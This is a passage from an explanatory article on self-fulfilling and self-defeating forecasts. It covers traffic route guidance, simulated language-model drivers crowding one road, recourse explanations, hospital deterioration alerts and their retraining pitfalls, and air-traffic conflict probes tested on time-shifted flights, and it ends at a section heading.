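*Link Travel Time Prediction for Decentralized Route Guidance Architectures* (Wunderlich, Kaufman and Smith, 2000) simulates the feedback loop on two parallel six-mile roads in Troy, Michigan. More than 2,500 cars entered within half an hour, too many for either road alone but not for both together. Cars without guidance all took the road that is faster when empty. The average trip took 18.15 minutes when no car had guidance, and 11.11 minutes when half the cars followed current travel times, with no forecast.

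The existing forecasting method did slightly worse than that. It recorded each travel time when a car left a stretch of road, but the route planner used that time for cars just entering, so it reacted late. The loop could settle on a forecast that reproduced itself exactly but still contained this error. Fully correcting the error made things worse, because the loop then never settled.

Wunderlich and colleagues therefore removed as much of the delay as they could without making the forecasts cycle. With half the cars guided, they could remove 70% of it, and the average trip fell to 10.30 minutes. With 80% guided, they had to add a little extra delay, but trips still averaged 10.33 minutes, compared with 11.27 when guided cars followed current travel times. The delay helps because it stops all the cars from reacting to the same news at once. When every car had guidance, the forecast saved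 only about 1%. The guided cars in these simulations always obeyed, so the results may not apply to drivers who sometimes ignore advice.

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It simulates an evacuation using data on highways in eastern Massachusetts, where four groups of travellers would all normally use the same vulnerable stretch of road. A planner recommends routes every 15 minutes for three hours. Travellers are more likely to comply if the recommended route is familiar and looks fast and uncongested, and if recent advice has worked well. The planner doesn't know how much each factor matters and learns this from the routes people take.

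An evacuation's score is the total travel time in hours, plus a penalty for each person who hasn't reached safety at the end, so a lower score is better.

| Planner | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No guidance, everyone takes the usual route | 27,020 |
| Equal shares to every route | 7,981 |
| Plans for current departures only, learns compliance | 3,529 |
| Plans for current departures only, knows compliance exactly | 3,505 |
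| Plans for all three hours, learns compliance | 3,318 |

In this setting, almost any guidance is far better than none. Among the sensible planners, looking ahead helps more than knowing exactly how people respond. In a separate comparison, learning during the evacuation cut the cost by about 3% and brought the planner close to the performance of one with perfect information. This is encouraging for designers who have only a rough model of how people respond. However, the simulated travellers followed the same kind of equation that the planner fitted to them, and real evacuees may not.

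### When everyone reacts alike

In one simulation, a warning meant to prevent crowding made it worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 AI agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that road, which might become congested, the average rose to 95 minutes.

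About 96% of the agents now used the same road, because each expected a crowd elsewhere. The warning was a forecast of how others would respond, and it proved wrong because the agents acted on it. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds, even though the agents saw their own long travel times every day and an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

Twelve groups of 20 human volunteers did much better, averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw the previous day's travel times or the message with the warning. They would have averaged roughly the same by tossing coins. Some people consistently followed the message and others consistently avoided the named road, so their choices roughly balanced. Ezaki and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the average, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

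The result also depends on the AI model. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for groups running Claude Haiku or Gemini, while a newer GPT model at its default setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. The underlying problem seems to be that the agents act alike, which giving them different information can reduce. In groups of 20 GPT agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all saw the previous day's times, 95 when all saw the warning, and 65 when five saw the warning and the other 15 saw the times.

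### The best result for each driver and for all of them

Even a correct forecast that everyone follows may not produce the best traffic. In the two-road example, everyone takes 17.5 minutes when 750 cars use A. With 625 on A, the average falls to 17.19 minutes, the lowest possible, but the 375 drivers on B take 2.5 minutes longer than those on A and would rather switch. The gap between the average when drivers choose for themselves and the lowest possible average can be larger. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses the network from Braess's paradox, which includes a tempting shortcut. If all drivers choose for themselves, they all take the shortcut and the average delay is 2 units. If half take each of the other two routes, the average is 1.5.

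A traffic centre could try to close this gap by displaying slightly inaccurate travel times. In *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026), accurate times can leave some simulated roads permanently congested, especially when drivers react strongly to small differences. Displaying times designed for efficiency reduces total travel time, but drivers may stop believing them because they differ from what drivers experience. More accurate times are more credible but make traffic less efficient.

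### Advice to rejected applicants

Explanations can have the same problem as forecasts when many people act on them. If an automated system rejects someone for a loan or a job interview, a recourse explanation tells them what to change before applying again. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* whether this advice still works once many applicants have followed it and the company has refitted its model to the new data.

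Their main example is a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The system might advise a rejected applicant to take the degree or to post code more often. The degree is a cause of being qualified because it teaches programming. GitHub activity is mostly an effect, since good programmers tend to post code, and an applicant can fake it with a tool that posts every day. Once enough applicants fake it, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill. The refitted model gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice to post more code.

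König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model accepts everyone whom the old model would have accepted after the change, however many people in the new data have followed the advice. They prove that this is guaranteed if

P(*L* | *X*, *A*) = P(*L* | *X*)

where *X* is the applicant's record after the change, *A* is the advice they followed, and *L* is whether they are qualified. In words, once the company has the new record, learning that the applicant followed advice tells it nothing more about their ability. Faked GitHub activity violates this, because an active applicant who was following advice is less likely to be a good programmer than one who was not.

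Acting on causes is safer but doesn't always work. In another example from the paper, everyone has a hidden level of autonomy. The most autonomous 45% of people are qualified without a degree, and the top 55% are qualified with one. People without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, while everyone with a degree is active. The company accepts anyone whose record indicates at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom are in the bottom 55% for autonomy.

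Suppose 200 of these people take a degree and reapply alongside 800 ordinary applicants, half of whom already have one. The degree helps only those near the top of the rejected group:

| | Applicants with a degree | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had one already | 400 | 220 |
| Took one on advice | 200 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 256 |

Only 43% of applicants with a degree are now qualified, so the refitted model rejects all of them, including those it used to accept. The advice targeted a real cause and made 36 people qualified, but it failed because the company used an effect, GitHub activity, to decide who received it. That selected people with low autonomy, which their new records no longer show.

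König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes stays valid under either of two conditions. One is that the hidden influences are new each time, such as the weather on the day of a patient's assessment. The other is that the old and new records reveal the same information about them, as they do when all the influences are added together. If neither holds, the company can guarantee validity only by also leaving effects out of its decision model, which may make the model much less accurate.

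In experiments, König and colleagues compared advice that aims to change the decision with advice that aims to make the applicant qualified. They refitted the models to data in which a third of the applicants had followed advice. In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who followed the first kind of advice dropped by nearly 80%. For the second kind, it did not change in any of the six settings. However, they had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly the first kind of advice can fail but don't estimate how often it would.

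### An action with its predicted result

In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) look for explanations that don't lead people to harm themselves. Their example is a car insurer that quotes a premium and explains it. Customers may then pay for a change, such as a safer car or a device that records their driving, and apply again. A customer is harmed if the change costs more than it saves on the premium.

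Many explanations give customers a simpler approximation of the model, which they must use to estimate the benefit of each change themselves. Vo and colleagues prove that an approximation can be safe for every customer only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that would lower the premium. Common methods don't guarantee this. In a simulation with 100 customers, one approximation led 49% to make themselves worse off, and LIME, a widely used method, misled 95%.

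The alternative is to pair one action with its predicted result, such as "Install this device, and your premium will be $800." If the current premium is $900 and the device costs $60, the customer can see that installing it saves $40, and would refuse if it cost $120. None of the simulated customers ended up worse off with this kind of explanation, even though the program picked the recommended actions at random.

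That result follows almost directly from the assumptions that customers know their own costs, that they either take the recommended action or change nothing, and that the company applies the same model when they come back. If the company refits the model first and the new premium is $860, the customer has spent $60 to save $40. Vo and colleagues treat customers as acting separately, so their guarantee does not cover a crowd whose responses change the model. An insurer could restore the guarantee by honouring the quoted premium, but a forecaster can't keep a travel time at 16 minutes once 1,000 drivers are on the road.

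"No harm" here also refers only to the premium the customer pays. A device could lower the premium without making the customer a safer driver, and König and colleagues warn against this kind of advice. A safe explanation for many people would need to give an accurate result for the stated action, and that action would need to change the outcome the model is meant to predict.

### From drivers and applicants to operators

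There seems to be no published simulation in which several professional operators act on the same forecast, so we can only reason from how their situation differs from that of the volunteers in the road experiment. Crowding is clearly a danger for operators too. Suppose four neighbouring control rooms see that a shared power line can carry another 100 megawatts, and each moves 40 megawatts onto it. Any one of them could do so safely, but together they overload the line by 60 megawatts. Operators with the same training and procedures may also react more alike than the volunteers did, which would make crowding worse.

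Unlike drivers, control rooms can reserve capacity. If the display subtracts 40 megawatts as soon as one operator confirms a plan, the next operator sees 60 left and the third sees 20. Operators can also telephone each other, and a supervisor can tell one room to use a more expensive remedy to benefit the whole grid, whereas the 375 drivers on the slower road would have to give up their own time. This advantage disappears if the company judges each room by its own costs, because the operators then have much the same incentives as the drivers.

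Averages are less reliable with so few people. Bottom found that routes became essentially random when simulated groups of cars were very small, and made the routes steadier by dividing each car into fractions. Operators can't be divided this way, so a designer should simulate each combination of choices the four rooms could make instead of an average response.

Unlike applicants, who have a reason to fake a good record, operators mostly want the line to stay within its limits, but an explanation can still direct them to the wrong action. Suppose a model uses the number of open alarms to forecast overloads, and the operator sees an explanation that closing five alarms would bring the risk below 50%. Closing them lowers the displayed risk without moving any power. If operators do this often, the alarm count stops being a useful warning, and the next model will give it less weight. Rerouting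 40 megawatts acts on the cause, so that advice should hold up better when the model is refitted, though König and colleagues' degree example shows that this isn't guaranteed if the model relies on effects as well as causes.

Guo and colleagues' simulation comes closest to a control room because its planner serves the whole system, although the travellers still choose for themselves. When the planner recommends the route a traveller would have taken anyway, we can't tell from the traveller's choice whether they comply with recommendations. The same problem affects response models fitted to a company's logs. An operator who reroutes after a warning may have been about to do so anyway, so a log full of accepted recommendations can greatly overstate the display's influence.

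## Hospital records: warnings that lead to treatment

Hospitals have been warning staff about individual patients for many years, so their records show how operators act on forecasts in ordinary work. Most of these warnings concern deterioration, a worsening that may soon require intensive care. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from warning to treatment at two hospitals in Brisbane. Software turns a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. If the score reaches an alert level, the nurse must examine the patient and, in more serious cases, notify a doctor, who may change the treatment. The highest scores trigger an immediate call to the medical emergency team. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, across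 some 116,000 admissions.

The score is only one reason staff act. Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors, and the doctors said a nurse's concern about a patient mattered more to them than the score.

Successful treatment changes a hospital's records. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are breathing abnormally fast, and early treatment reduces the share of them who become critically ill from 40% to 10%. Of the other 800, 5% become critically ill. Before the hospital has a warning system, nobody treats the 200 early, and 80 + 40 = 120 patients become critically ill. The hospital then introduces a warning for fast breathing, staff treat everyone it flags, and the total falls to 20 + 40 = 60.

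The warning has halved the number of critically ill patients, but 180 of its 200 alerts now look false. Of those 180 patients, 120 would have been fine anyway, and early treatment kept the other 60 from becoming critically ill. As with the averted overloads, the records don't show which patients were in which group.

The usual accuracy score, the AUC (area under the curve), also falls. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC of the warning for fast breathing falls from 0.77 on records from before its introduction to 0.57 on records from afterwards.

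### The early warning paradox

In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in data from King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well a patient's age and level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, each predict death within 24 hours on its own. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did far better.

A low haemoglobin level can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat effectively if they act quickly, but they can't treat old age. A hospital that chose its warnings by their accuracy on past records would send doctors to the oldest patient on the ward instead of the one who might be bleeding.

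This deliberately simple comparison doesn't prove that treatment made haemoglobin look useless. Proving it would require knowing how many patients with low haemoglobin would have died without treatment. Haemoglobin may also predict poorly for other reasons, for instance because many people have mild, long-standing anaemia that puts them in no immediate danger.

Researchers often report that machine-learning systems beat traditional warning scores on past records. Logan Ellis and colleagues consider such comparisons flawed because staff were already acting on the traditional score when the hospital collected the data, so each patient whom that score helped to save looks like a false alarm. A perfect warning system would flag only patients whom staff could save, in time to save them, so its warnings would appear to predict survival.

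*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes a related flaw in testing a system on records from before it was introduced. These tests count alerts that never reached anyone. If a nurse had received the first alert, the patient's later readings might have changed, and so might the later alerts.

Logan Ellis and colleagues propose predicting when a patient enters a "risk state" instead of predicting death. An infection or a bleed puts a patient in this state, and only some patients in it die. A model would estimate each patient's underlying health from the records, learn what is stable for that patient, and prompt staff to examine anyone who departs from it. One existing model can generate a score for organ failure at any point in a patient's stay.

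Predicting a risk state is attractive because successful treatment doesn't change the fact that the patient was in danger. But nobody observes a risk state directly, so it is harder to tell whether an alarm was right, and the model's training records still contain the effects of treatment. The proposal is untested, and the plan is to develop it within a randomised trial.

### A harmful forecast with a rising score

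Although the helpful warning in the ward example lowered its own accuracy score, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2023) proves that a harmful forecast can raise its score. In the paper's main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with better forecasts, who are those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

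Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. (These percentages are invented.) The model learns from the old records, so it forecasts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second, and both forecasts are right at the time.

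| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model has only two possible forecasts, its AUC is the average of two shares, which here are the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of those who died who had the worse one. Under the old policy, both shares are 300 in 500, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, they are 300 in 400 and 400 in 600, so the AUC is about 0.71. The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, yet the model now seems better at predicting who will survive.

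"Harm" here means only the predicted outcome. The new policy also spares 500 people the side effects of radiotherapy, but the centre could have spared as many, with no extra deaths, by withholding radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours.

The paper derives a general rule for whether a change in AUC means harm or benefit:

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
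|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the ward example in the last. The rule holds only if the model sorts patients into two groups, staff previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats exactly one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet all of these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the rule as a way to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without proper testing, and they don't recommend it for evaluating new models. In their simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even without extreme treatment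 effects.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a possible case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model puts patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that level. Without ECMO, more of them may die. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives these patients ECMO.

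A forecast can hide the evidence of whether it was right even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change what happens, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If a forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, it causes no extra death, but the hospital can't learn from that death whether the forecast was right.

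### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated (its forecasts match the observed rates) both on the old records and after its introduction, using it has not changed anyone's chance of the predicted outcome.

In the radiotherapy example, the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which was correct while they received radiotherapy. If the forecast is still correct after the centre stops treating them, then 40% survive without treatment too, so the treatment did not improve their survival rate. The model therefore stays calibrated only if each group's treatment stays the same or changes in a way that doesn't affect the outcome.

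The proof relies on the same simple setting, with two groups whose forecasts differ. With more kinds of patient, gains and losses could cancel out. If two equal-sized groups share a 40% survival forecast, and the new policy raises survival to 50% in one and lowers it to 30% in the other, the forecast still looks calibrated. The result also doesn't apply to self-consistent forecasts, which already allow for the response and so would usually be wrong on the old records.

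Checking calibration can reveal harm that doesn't show up in the AUC. After the change of policy, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, half as many as forecast. But researchers report calibration much less often than the AUC, and an engineer who sees the error might respond by refitting the model. The refitted model would forecast 20% survival for these patients, the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the forecast would stay correct indefinitely. In the general theory, this harmful policy is called performatively stable.

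### An accurate alert that changed nothing

A good accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a warning helps patients. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) measured accuracy and benefit separately on eight wards of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis in 2011. Its model used 36 measurements, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, to predict which patients would need intensive care. The researchers paired wards with similar alert rates and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the alerts. On those wards, the system paged the nurse in charge, who was supposed to assess the patient and call a doctor. On the other four, the system stored the alerts without sending them, so these were withheld forecasts.

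The model was good at finding patients in danger. Of the 2,353 patients with an alert, 15.2% went to intensive care, compared with 2.9% of the other 17,678. The death rates were 10.4% and 1.2%. Half of the alerts for patients who went to intensive care came at least 25.5 hours before the transfer, which should have left time to act. But sending the alerts made no detectable difference:

| Patients with an alert | Alert sent (1,194) | Alert stored (1,159) |
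|---|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 192 (16.1%) | 166 (14.3%) |
| Died | 127 (10.6%) | 117 (10.1%) |

The stored alerts also show how many of the apparent false alarms were averted events. About 85% of patients with an alert never went to intensive care, and the share was 86% on the wards where nobody saw the alerts, so the alerts can't be the reason. Those patients either were never in serious danger or would have recovered with usual care. If every ward had received the alerts, their designers could have argued that nurses had prevented many of those transfers.

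The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the table puts the effect on the death rate between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3, and the true range is wider because patients on the same ward share staff. Transfer to intensive care is also hard to interpret as an outcome, because it is a decision by staff as well as a sign of deterioration. A useful alert might increase transfers by prompting staff to move patients sooner.

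Bailey and colleagues suggest that the alert failed because it relied on nurses to phone doctors and wasn't linked to any specific treatment. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two later randomised trials in which alerts for acute kidney injury did change treatment. In the first, doctors used the recommended set of treatments more often, and in the second, they stopped more drugs that can damage the kidneys. Neither trial found an overall benefit for patients. At non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts.

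*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports a more hopeful result from a British hospital, where an automated system sent alerts directly to a rapid response team. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524, more of them led to treatment with fluids or antibiotics, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. However, the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes at the hospital could explain some or all of the improvement.

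### Retraining on treated patients

Engineers usually retrain a model when its accuracy falls, and sometimes this is the right response. During the first wave of Covid-19, the mix of patients changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts. But accuracy can also appear to fall because treatment is working. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published hospital model and changed some of the patients' records as if staff had acted on its alerts and prevented some of the predicted events. Measured accuracy dropped sharply as the simulated staff acted more often and treatment worked better, although the model was as good as before.

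Retraining the model in this situation can undo the benefit. In the ward example, only 10% of the patients with fast breathing become critically ill once staff treat them all. A model trained on those records predicts only a 10% risk for patients with this dangerous sign, so if the hospital issues warnings only above 20%, the warnings stop. Staff then stop treating these patients early, and the number who become critically ill rises from 60 back to 120.

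*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates the same sequence with a risk that varies continuously. Without a model, about half of the cases end badly. The first model's warnings reduce this share to about 1 in 33, but a model retrained on the records of these better outcomes raises it back to about half.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues ran larger simulations with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity here is the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged, so the retrained model would raise more false alarms.

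One model can also spoil the data for another. When staff had acted on a model for kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When staff used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This happens because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the usual link between a patient's early signs and death weakens. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports the team's main recommendation that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced.

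In these simulations, the researchers chose how often staff acted and how well treatment worked, so the results show that retraining can do serious damage but not how quickly a real hospital's model would deteriorate.

### Withholding some warnings

Withholding the warning for some randomly chosen patients is the most direct way to learn what happens without it. These cases show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its predictions, and they are suitable for retraining it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle learns in the same way, from answers that nobody reads.

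Withholding warnings harms patients. In the ward example, estimating the 40% risk to within ten percentage points would require withholding the warning from about 92 patients with fast breathing. About 28 of them would become critically ill when a warning would have prevented it. Withholding a warning does the most harm when the warning works well, but that is also when ordinary records are most misleading and the hospital most needs the withheld cases.

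The ethical objection is weaker for a new alert, because nobody knows yet whether it helps. Bailey and colleagues' alert had no detectable benefit, and the deaths in the kidney trial suggest that an alert might do harm, so patients without one aren't necessarily worse off. The objection is stronger once staff rely on an alert. Ansari and colleagues argue that its absence may then put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the attention they get, since a nurse who expects a warning may be reassured when none comes.

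Two trial designs reduce the problem. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial on 45 wards that began in 2019. At first the system hid its sepsis alerts on every ward, and then the trial switched them on for five more wards every two months, in random order. Every ward eventually gets the alerts, and the hospital records hidden forecasts only during a phased introduction that it might have needed anyway. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* is the plan for a smaller trial in London. All 200 patients will wear sensors, but only half will be in the group with alerts. Staff will still check everyone's vital signs every four to six hours, so the other half will still receive normal care.

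Withholding forecasts can show whether a model is accurate, but deciding whether to use it requires comparing patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give a random subset of caregivers access to the model. If their patients do better than other caregivers' patients, the model helps, regardless of how its AUC changes.

The drawback of such a trial is that it needs many patients. Detecting a fall in deaths among flagged patients from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 flagged patients in each group, nearly three times as many as in the St. Louis trial. Randomising whole wards would require even more. The sepsis trial was planned to include 65,250 patients. A trial also measures the benefit of only one version of a model, with the staff and treatments of the time, and a hospital can't repeat it after every update.

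### Correcting the records instead

Hospitals don't have to withhold warnings if they can work out from their records what would have happened without them. The simplest method is to record treatment and include it in the model as another variable, but this works only if treated and untreated patients are alike in every way the model doesn't already take into account.

Treated patients usually differ from untreated ones, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest, partly on information that the model lacks, such as a nurse's concern. As with the factory's phone calls in the grid example, this can make treatment look less effective than it is, or even harmful. Ansari and colleagues warn that treatment often raises the predicted risk in such models, which makes the original problem worse. Logan Ellis and colleagues expect the same difficulty with blood transfusions, even in their model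 with a single measurement.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This might help with self-fulfilling forecasts if some doctors continue treatment despite a poor prognosis. But if staff act on every warning, the influenced outcomes are exactly those of the high-risk patients. In the ward example, leaving these outcomes out would remove all 200 patients with fast breathing, and the model would have no data about them.

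Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's effect separately and use it to correct the model's accuracy figures. In the ward example, 10% of flagged patients become critically ill. If the hospital knows that early treatment lowers their risk by 30 percentage points, and that none of them would have received it without the warning, it can add back the 30 points to recover the original 40%. In simulations where the alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of alerts that proved right was about 65% below its true value, while the corrected share stayed close to it.

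The method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get without a trial of the treatment. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a score like the one in Brisbane, which staff recalculate throughout a patient's stay.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij treat the hospital with the display and the hospital without it as two settings, or domains, and use data from one to draw conclusions about the other. They call this causal domain shift. It relies on the idea behind action-conditional forecasts, that the display affects the outcome only through what staff do. To recover the risk without the display, the hospital takes three steps:

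1. From current records, estimate the risk for each kind of patient under each treatment.
2. Ask doctors which treatment they would choose before they see the forecast, and then show it to them.
3. Average the risks from the first step, using the choices from the second.

Suppose that doctors who see the warning treat 90% of patients with fast breathing. The recorded risk is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%, and a retrained model would predict the same. If the same doctors would have treated only 20% of these patients without the warning, the corrected risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. This is the risk under the doctors' usual care, which includes early treatment for some patients, so it is lower than the 40% risk without any early treatment.

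A hospital can also use this method to estimate the effect of a model's forecasts before introducing the model. One doctor sees the forecast and records which treatment they would choose. A second doctor, who hasn't seen it, decides on the actual treatment, so the forecast doesn't influence the patient's care.

No patient loses a warning, but the extra questions take staff time, and a second doctor is expensive. Doctors may also act differently at three in the morning than they say they would. Writing down a plan first might make them slower to change it when the warning appears. Volunteers who judged students' records were slower to change their first answer when they had spent longer on it.

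Like the simpler corrections, the method fails if the hospital doesn't record everything that influences both treatment and outcome, such as the nurse's concern. It also fails if the display changes something that nobody records as treatment. In Brisbane, for example, a slightly raised score leads to more frequent checks, which could help a patient even if no doctor changes the prescription.

Boeken and colleagues also require that any combination of patient and treatment that would occur without the display must still occur with it. If doctors treat every patient with fast breathing, the records contain no untreated ones, so there is no data for estimating the 40% in the calculation above. Boeken and colleagues' own simulation has this gap. Everyone above the threshold gets the treatment, so the fitted curve has to be extrapolated from lower-risk cases. The more reliably staff act on a warning,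 the less evidence the records contain about what it prevents. A hospital with no records of untreated patients has to rely on records from before the warning existed, which go out of date as patients and treatments change, or withhold some warnings after all.

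## Air traffic records: predicted conflicts that controllers prevent

Air traffic control is an extreme case of this problem, because controllers prevent almost every event that their software predicts. At high altitude, two aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict, or loss of separation, occurs when they break both limits at once. Withholding some warnings would not show how many conflicts the software had predicted correctly, because controllers also look for conflicts themselves.

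A conflict alert extends each aircraft's current course a short way into the future, often less than a minute, and marks both aircraft on the radar screen if their paths come too close. A conflict probe looks up to about 20 minutes ahead and can also use flight plans and wind forecasts. Some probes allow trial planning, which lets the controller test a change, such as a climb to 35,000 feet, before issuing it to the pilot as an instruction, or clearance. The software checks the new path against the surrounding traffic, producing an action-conditional forecast for that clearance.

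An alert has to leave time for the controller to notice it, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it, and for the pilot and the aircraft to respond. Looking further ahead allows more time but produces more warnings about aircraft that were about to turn or level off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has tested this trade-off with controllers. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that a preliminary 2018 study suggested that looking 30 or 35 seconds ahead instead of 40 might reduce unnecessary alerts without making traffic less safe.

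### Creating conflicts from recorded flights

To measure how often a conflict probe is wrong, an engineer needs traffic that contains conflicts, but recorded traffic has almost none. Time-shifting creates conflicts by moving recorded flights earlier or later. In 2004, *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, by Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee, applied this method to test a probe that used only each aircraft's position and velocity.

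For example, two aircraft might fly at the same altitude, each at 8 nautical miles a minute, on paths that cross at a right angle. In the recording, flight A passes the crossing point at 10:00 and flight B at 10:06, so they never come within 30 nautical miles of each other. If the engineer shifts all of flight B's recorded times six minutes earlier, both aircraft reach the crossing at 10:00, and they lose separation about 27 seconds before that.

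The probe then processes the shifted flights as if they were live. The engineer counts a correct alert if it warns about this pair five minutes before they lose separation, and a missed alert for that look-ahead time if it doesn't. Suppose B turned onto its final course only three minutes before the crossing. Five minutes before the crossing, a straight line along B's course at that time leads somewhere else, so the probe misses the conflict. That line might also lead towards a third aircraft that B never approaches, which would produce a false alert.

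If the shifted traffic contains 40 conflicts that the probe could have predicted five minutes ahead, and it predicts 28 of them, the missed-alert rate is 12 in 40, or 30%. If it gave 70 alerts in total at that range, the other 42 were false, a rate of 60%. (These counts are invented.)

Shifting flights at random could create too many conflicts, or unrealistic ones. Bilimoria and colleagues therefore simulated the same flights without a controller, using the initial flight plans and the day's wind forecasts. They then shifted the recorded flights until the number of conflicts, the angles between the aircraft and several other features matched the simulation. They obtained 546 conflicts from almost eight hours of traffic around Indianapolis in 1999, which included more than 2,500 flights.

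The probe's error rates rose steeply as the look-ahead time increased to five minutes, then more slowly towards 100%. False alerts were more common than missed alerts at every look-ahead time. In more than half of the conflicts and near encounters, an aircraft changed its route or altitude shortly beforehand. When Bilimoria and colleagues excluded errors that these changes could explain, the error rates at short look-ahead times fell substantially. Much of the error therefore came from missing information about the aircraft's intended routes and altitudes.

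But controllers may have ordered some of those changes to resolve other conflicts. For example, a controller may have turned flight B to pass behind a third aircraft. After the shift, B still makes the turn, even though that aircraft may be far away. The shifted traffic therefore represents neither normal traffic nor traffic without controllers, because it includes the instructions controllers gave on the day but not those they would have given on seeing A and B converge.

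This is a minor problem when comparing two probes, since both are tested on the same traffic, but a more serious one when estimating how often a probe would be right if nobody intervened. Time-shifting also can't show how controllers respond to an alert, because no controller sees one.

### Acting before the alert

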